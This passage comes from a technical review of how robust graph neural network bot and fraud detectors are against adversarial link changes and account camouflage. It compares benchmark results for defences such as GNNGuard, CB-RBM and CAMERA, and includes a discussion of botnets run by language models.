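| H2GCN | 83 → 39 | 69 → 27 | 61 → 28 | 30 → 13 |
| APPNP | 72 → 58 | 68 → 56 | 59 → 37 | 28 → 25 |
| GNNGuard | 77 → 58 | 68 → 59 | 67 → 1 | 28 → 9 |
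| GraphSAGE with low-rank defence | 77 → 72 | 70 → 68 | 60 → 60 | 27 → 27 |
| MLP (no links) | 64 | 71 | 58 | 30 |

GraphSAGE and H2GCN, which keep a node's own features separate from its neighbors' features, lost much less than the GCN but still ended far below the MLP. On Citeseer and Snap, the MLP beat every GNN tested, with or without defenses.

GPR-GNN and FAGCN also have a separate term for a node's own features but gained little from it. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture. A likely explanation is that training on a graph where neighbours are informative does little to make a model rely on that term. APPNP, which mixes the node's own prediction back in with a fixed weight at every step, resisted the changes much better but was 11 points less accurate than the GCN on the unaltered Cora.

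The low-rank defence simplifies the table of links, keeping broad patterns and losing isolated links. With this defence, a GCN scored 53% on the altered Cora and GraphSAGE scored 72%, so the separate path and the defence complement each other.

FB100 is the closest of these graphs to a bot dataset, with two classes and the same edge homophily as TwiBot-20 (0.53). On FB100, the GCN misclassified every target node, and the best model beat the MLP by two points, compared with seven on Cora. When links carry little information about class, a defence can at best restore a GNN to about the performance of a model that uses only the features.

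GNNGuard's collapse on FB100 is relevant to the detectors that drop dissimilar neighbours. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) shows that feature similarity cannot be used to distinguish malicious links from ordinary ones on heterophilic graphs, because many ordinary links there also join dissimilar nodes. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (2024) describes a later approach to defence that trains a GNN to imitate an MLP. Like the MLP, such a GNN should be unaffected by altered links, but presumably also vulnerable to disguised profiles.

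### How far to trust these scores

Nettack chose its changes to mislead a GCN rather than the model under test. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that defences do much worse when the changes are designed against them, and that some do worse than an undefended GCN. A GCN with the low-rank defence fell to 24% accuracy in one setting and 9% in another. GraphSAGE with the same defence can also fall back on a node's own features, but its 72% on Cora is still optimistic.

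Attack results also depend on which nodes are targeted. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attack methods and a common procedure. They found that the usual way of picking targets leaves out many well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. In their test on Cora, which included such nodes, changing one link made a tuned GCN misclassify 13% to 32% of the targets it had previously classified correctly, depending on the attack method. For GNNGuard the range was 6% to 8%. The classification of new accounts with few links is probably the easiest to change.

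Tests cannot cover every possible change to a graph, so Zhu and colleagues also calculated how many changes a prediction is guaranteed to withstand. They took each model's most common prediction across many randomly altered copies of the graph, which makes it possible to prove that a limited number of changes cannot alter the result. On Cora, correct predictions were guaranteed to withstand an average of less than one added link: 0.17 for the GCN, 0.53 for H2GCN and 0.95 for APPNP.

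Changes spread across the whole graph do less damage than targeted ones when they are made after training. When the researchers altered 20% of all links at that stage, most models lost less than two points on average. But altering them before training cut the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83% to 32%. A bot operator's changes resemble targeted ones more closely, because they all involve the operator's own accounts.

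### How camouflage differs from benchmark attacks

Benchmark attacks give the attacker powers that an operator lacks, and withhold one that an operator has.

| | Nettack tests | Camouflaged account |
|---|---|---|
| Node to be misclassified | Any node the researchers pick | The operator's own account |
| Links that can change | Any link of that node, in either direction | Links the account makes itself |
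| Profile and posts | Fixed | Under the operator's control |
| Knowledge | The training labels and a substitute GCN | Mainly which accounts the platform removes |

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, criticise attacks that change both directions of a link at once. Anyone can create accounts that follow a target, but changing whom the target follows would usually mean breaking into its account. The researchers therefore tested models with the target's outgoing links held fixed. On a citation network, a GCN's accuracy still fell from 89.5% to 12.0% under the largest attack in the comparison, because a GCN treats links in both directions alike.

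A GCN that averaged only over the links a node makes kept its 86.5% accuracy against changes designed for an ordinary GCN, but dropped to 10.5% when Hou and colleagues designed changes against this version. The harmful changes were now in the links of the target's neighbours. An MLP scored 73.5% throughout. Hou and colleagues recommend using links in both directions with different weights, normally with more weight on the links a node makes.

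A bot detector has to trust an account's followers more than the accounts it follows, because an operator can make its account follow anyone but cannot easily make humans follow it back. Hou and colleagues note that their method allows for this by giving incoming links more weight. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap between bots and humans in TwiBot-22 for the follower relation than for the following relation, which fits this idea. The evidence is weak, because both gaps are small and an operator can also have its bots follow one another. But it suggests that detectors should keep the two directions separate, as BotRGCN and RGT do, and that merging them in a GCN makes camouflage easier.

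A test on money laundering comes closer to what an account can do. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, allowed changes only to the destination of payments, because a launderer can reroute outgoing payments but not change who sends the incoming ones. Changes learned by an optimisation method reduced detection much more than changes made without learning. Adding altered graphs to the training data consistently made detectors more robust. These are worst-case results, because the simulated adversary knew the whole model and could reroute anyone's payments.

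### A detector tested against four kinds of disguise

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, built a detector, CB-RBM, around the fact that an operator can shape a bot's features but not those of the ordinary accounts around it. They trained it only on accounts with no abuse reports. It learns how an account's features normally relate to the average of its neighbours' features, and flags accounts that depart from this relationship.

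They tested it on 153,000 Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of which were used for phishing, and on 11,000 Reddit users, 3.3% of whom were banned. They added simulated hostile accounts with four kinds of disguise, two of which match this report's definitions of camouflage. In one, the account has an ordinary account's features but a random neighbourhood. In the other, it keeps fraudulent features but links to ten well-connected ordinary accounts. The table shows ROC AUC.

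| Detector | Ethereum, features disguised | Ethereum, links disguised | Reddit, features disguised | Reddit, links disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only (a standard RBM) | 51.3 | 86.8 | 52.4 | 60.0 |
| GCN | 84.0 | 97.8 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.6 | 98.6 | 55.1 | 83.2 |
| CB-RBM | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 97.3 |

The features-only model ignores the graph, so its score was the same however the links changed, but it was close to guessing once the features were copied. GraphSAGE, which uses labels, was slightly better than CB-RBM against disguised links on Ethereum, where it had 932 labelled phishing wallets. On Reddit it had only 166 labelled accounts and did much worse.

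CB-RBM's near-perfect scores against disguised features are due in large part to how the disguise was simulated. The simulation gave disguised accounts random noise as their neighbourhood average, which no real account would have. A bot that copies a human's profile and follows ordinary people would look far more consistent. Bayram and Cordy confirm that accounts with ordinary features and an ordinary neighbourhood consistently escape detection, and that an account that gains enough genuine connections becomes indistinguishable from a legitimate one.

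The detector is also sensitive to its training data. When 10% of the supposedly legitimate training accounts were fraudulent, the share of link-disguised wallets it caught fell from 97% to 39%. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary accounts, it caught 88% of the link-disguised accounts on Reddit. If 3.3% of accounts were hostile and all used that disguise, more than 60% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary users.

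### Accounts run by language models

Language models make feature camouflage easier because they can write a convincing profile and many varied posts for every bot. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes an early case on Twitter, the fox8 botnet. The paper reports that Botometer, which uses over 1,000 features, gave these bots scores near zero, meaning human, though that version of Botometer predated ChatGPT. The bots' connections were more revealing, because they interacted with one another, linked to a common set of websites and used similar hashtags. But the researchers knew of the botnet only because some bots had posted text that revealed them as bots, so better-run botnets may not show the same patterns.

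*TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a detector for such accounts, also reports that existing detectors perform markedly worse on them. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) simulated accounts run by language models whose network of links also resembled a human one. GNN detectors reached F1 scores of 60–70% on these accounts, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. When a small language model ran the accounts, a GNN classified 61.9% correctly, compared with 80.5% and 72.7% on two earlier simulations. Those simulations also used language models, so the human-like links probably explain part of the difference, although the simulations may differ in other ways.

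### CAMERA and text written to look benign

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMERA*, address what they call semantic camouflage, where fraudsters write in the manner of ordinary users, for example by posting plausible criticism in order to manipulate reviews. Their detector uses no labels. A language model turns each node's text into a list of numbers, and three components, called experts, each measure a different deviation:

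- The graph expert subtracts a GCN's output, computed over the node and its neighbours, from the node's own representation.
- The semantic expert compresses the node's representation, reconstructs it and keeps the difference.
- The global expert compares the node with a transformed average of all nodes.

A small network weights the experts for each node, using both the node's own representation and the average of its neighbours' representations, whereas BotHP scores each of its two representations separately. Training pushes all deviations towards zero. Since most nodes are genuine, the model learns to reproduce ordinary patterns best, and fraudulent nodes should keep larger deviations.

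The table shows ROC AUC on four datasets. "Best other method" is the highest score among nine earlier detectors that also train without labels.

| Version | Reddit | Instagram | Amazon Video | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMERA | 65.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 61.7 |
| Graph expert only | 61.4 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 60.3 |
| Semantic expert only | 54.4 | 53.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| Global expert only | 54.0 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
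| CAMERA with a smaller text model | 61.5 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Best other method | 64.1 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 48.6 |

CAMERA did best on all four, but its scores of 58 to 65 were not far above guessing. Three detectors that remove links between dissimilar nodes scored 61 to 64 on Reddit but only 44 to 48 on Instagram, where they ranked fraudsters as slightly more normal than genuine users. Such methods have few links to remove when fraudsters' text resembles that of their neighbours.

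The graph expert alone scored within four points of the full model on every dataset and always beat the semantic expert, which uses only a node's own text. The graph expert relies on text as well as links, since it compares a node's text with its neighbours' text, and this comparison helped more than the node's text alone. Replacing the language model's representations with those of SentenceBERT, a smaller text model, lowered scores by 4 to 9 points, so the disguised text still contained traces that a stronger model could detect.

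Pan and colleagues infer camouflage from the small difference between fraudsters and their neighbours. They never compare the same accounts with and without a disguise, which limits what their experiments show about camouflage. Another limitation is that their training settings vary widely, from 15 passes through the data on Instagram to 1,200 on Reddit. Performance changed smoothly with two other settings, but a platform without labels would have no direct way to choose the best settings.

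### Which encoder to rely on

When only the links are disguised, the graph-agnostic encoder is the safer of the two because it doesn't use the account's connections. BotHP, by He and colleagues, is designed largely for this case. The protection depends on an informative profile, as the features-only score of 60 on Reddit illustrates.

When only the profile and posts are disguised, the graph-agnostic encoder fails and any remaining evidence lies in the neighbourhood. The graph-aware encoder can use that evidence if the bots link to each other, as those in the fox8 botnet did, or if few humans follow them. But it averages the neighbours' features, so if all the bots in a cluster have disguised profiles, the average looks ordinary too, and the detector needs known labels or the cluster's shape to recognise the cluster.

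Neither encoder is reliable against an account that disguises both its connections and its content, and combining them does not help if both outputs resemble those for an ordinary account. *SCFCRC* (2025) targets both disguises, with a filter for camouflaged features and several specialised networks for different combinations of edge types. Like any such detector, it can only use differences that the operator has failed to hide.

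The signals that survive these changes lie mostly outside a single account's profile and list of links. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points to bursts of synchronised activity, unusually dense groups and repetitive sequences of actions, which text models tend to miss. These patterns come from coordination, and an operator who removes them loses some of the reach that made the botnet worth running. The same paper recommends training detectors on older data and testing them on current accounts, including very active genuine users. Few of the bot detectors compared in earlier sections have been tested in either way.
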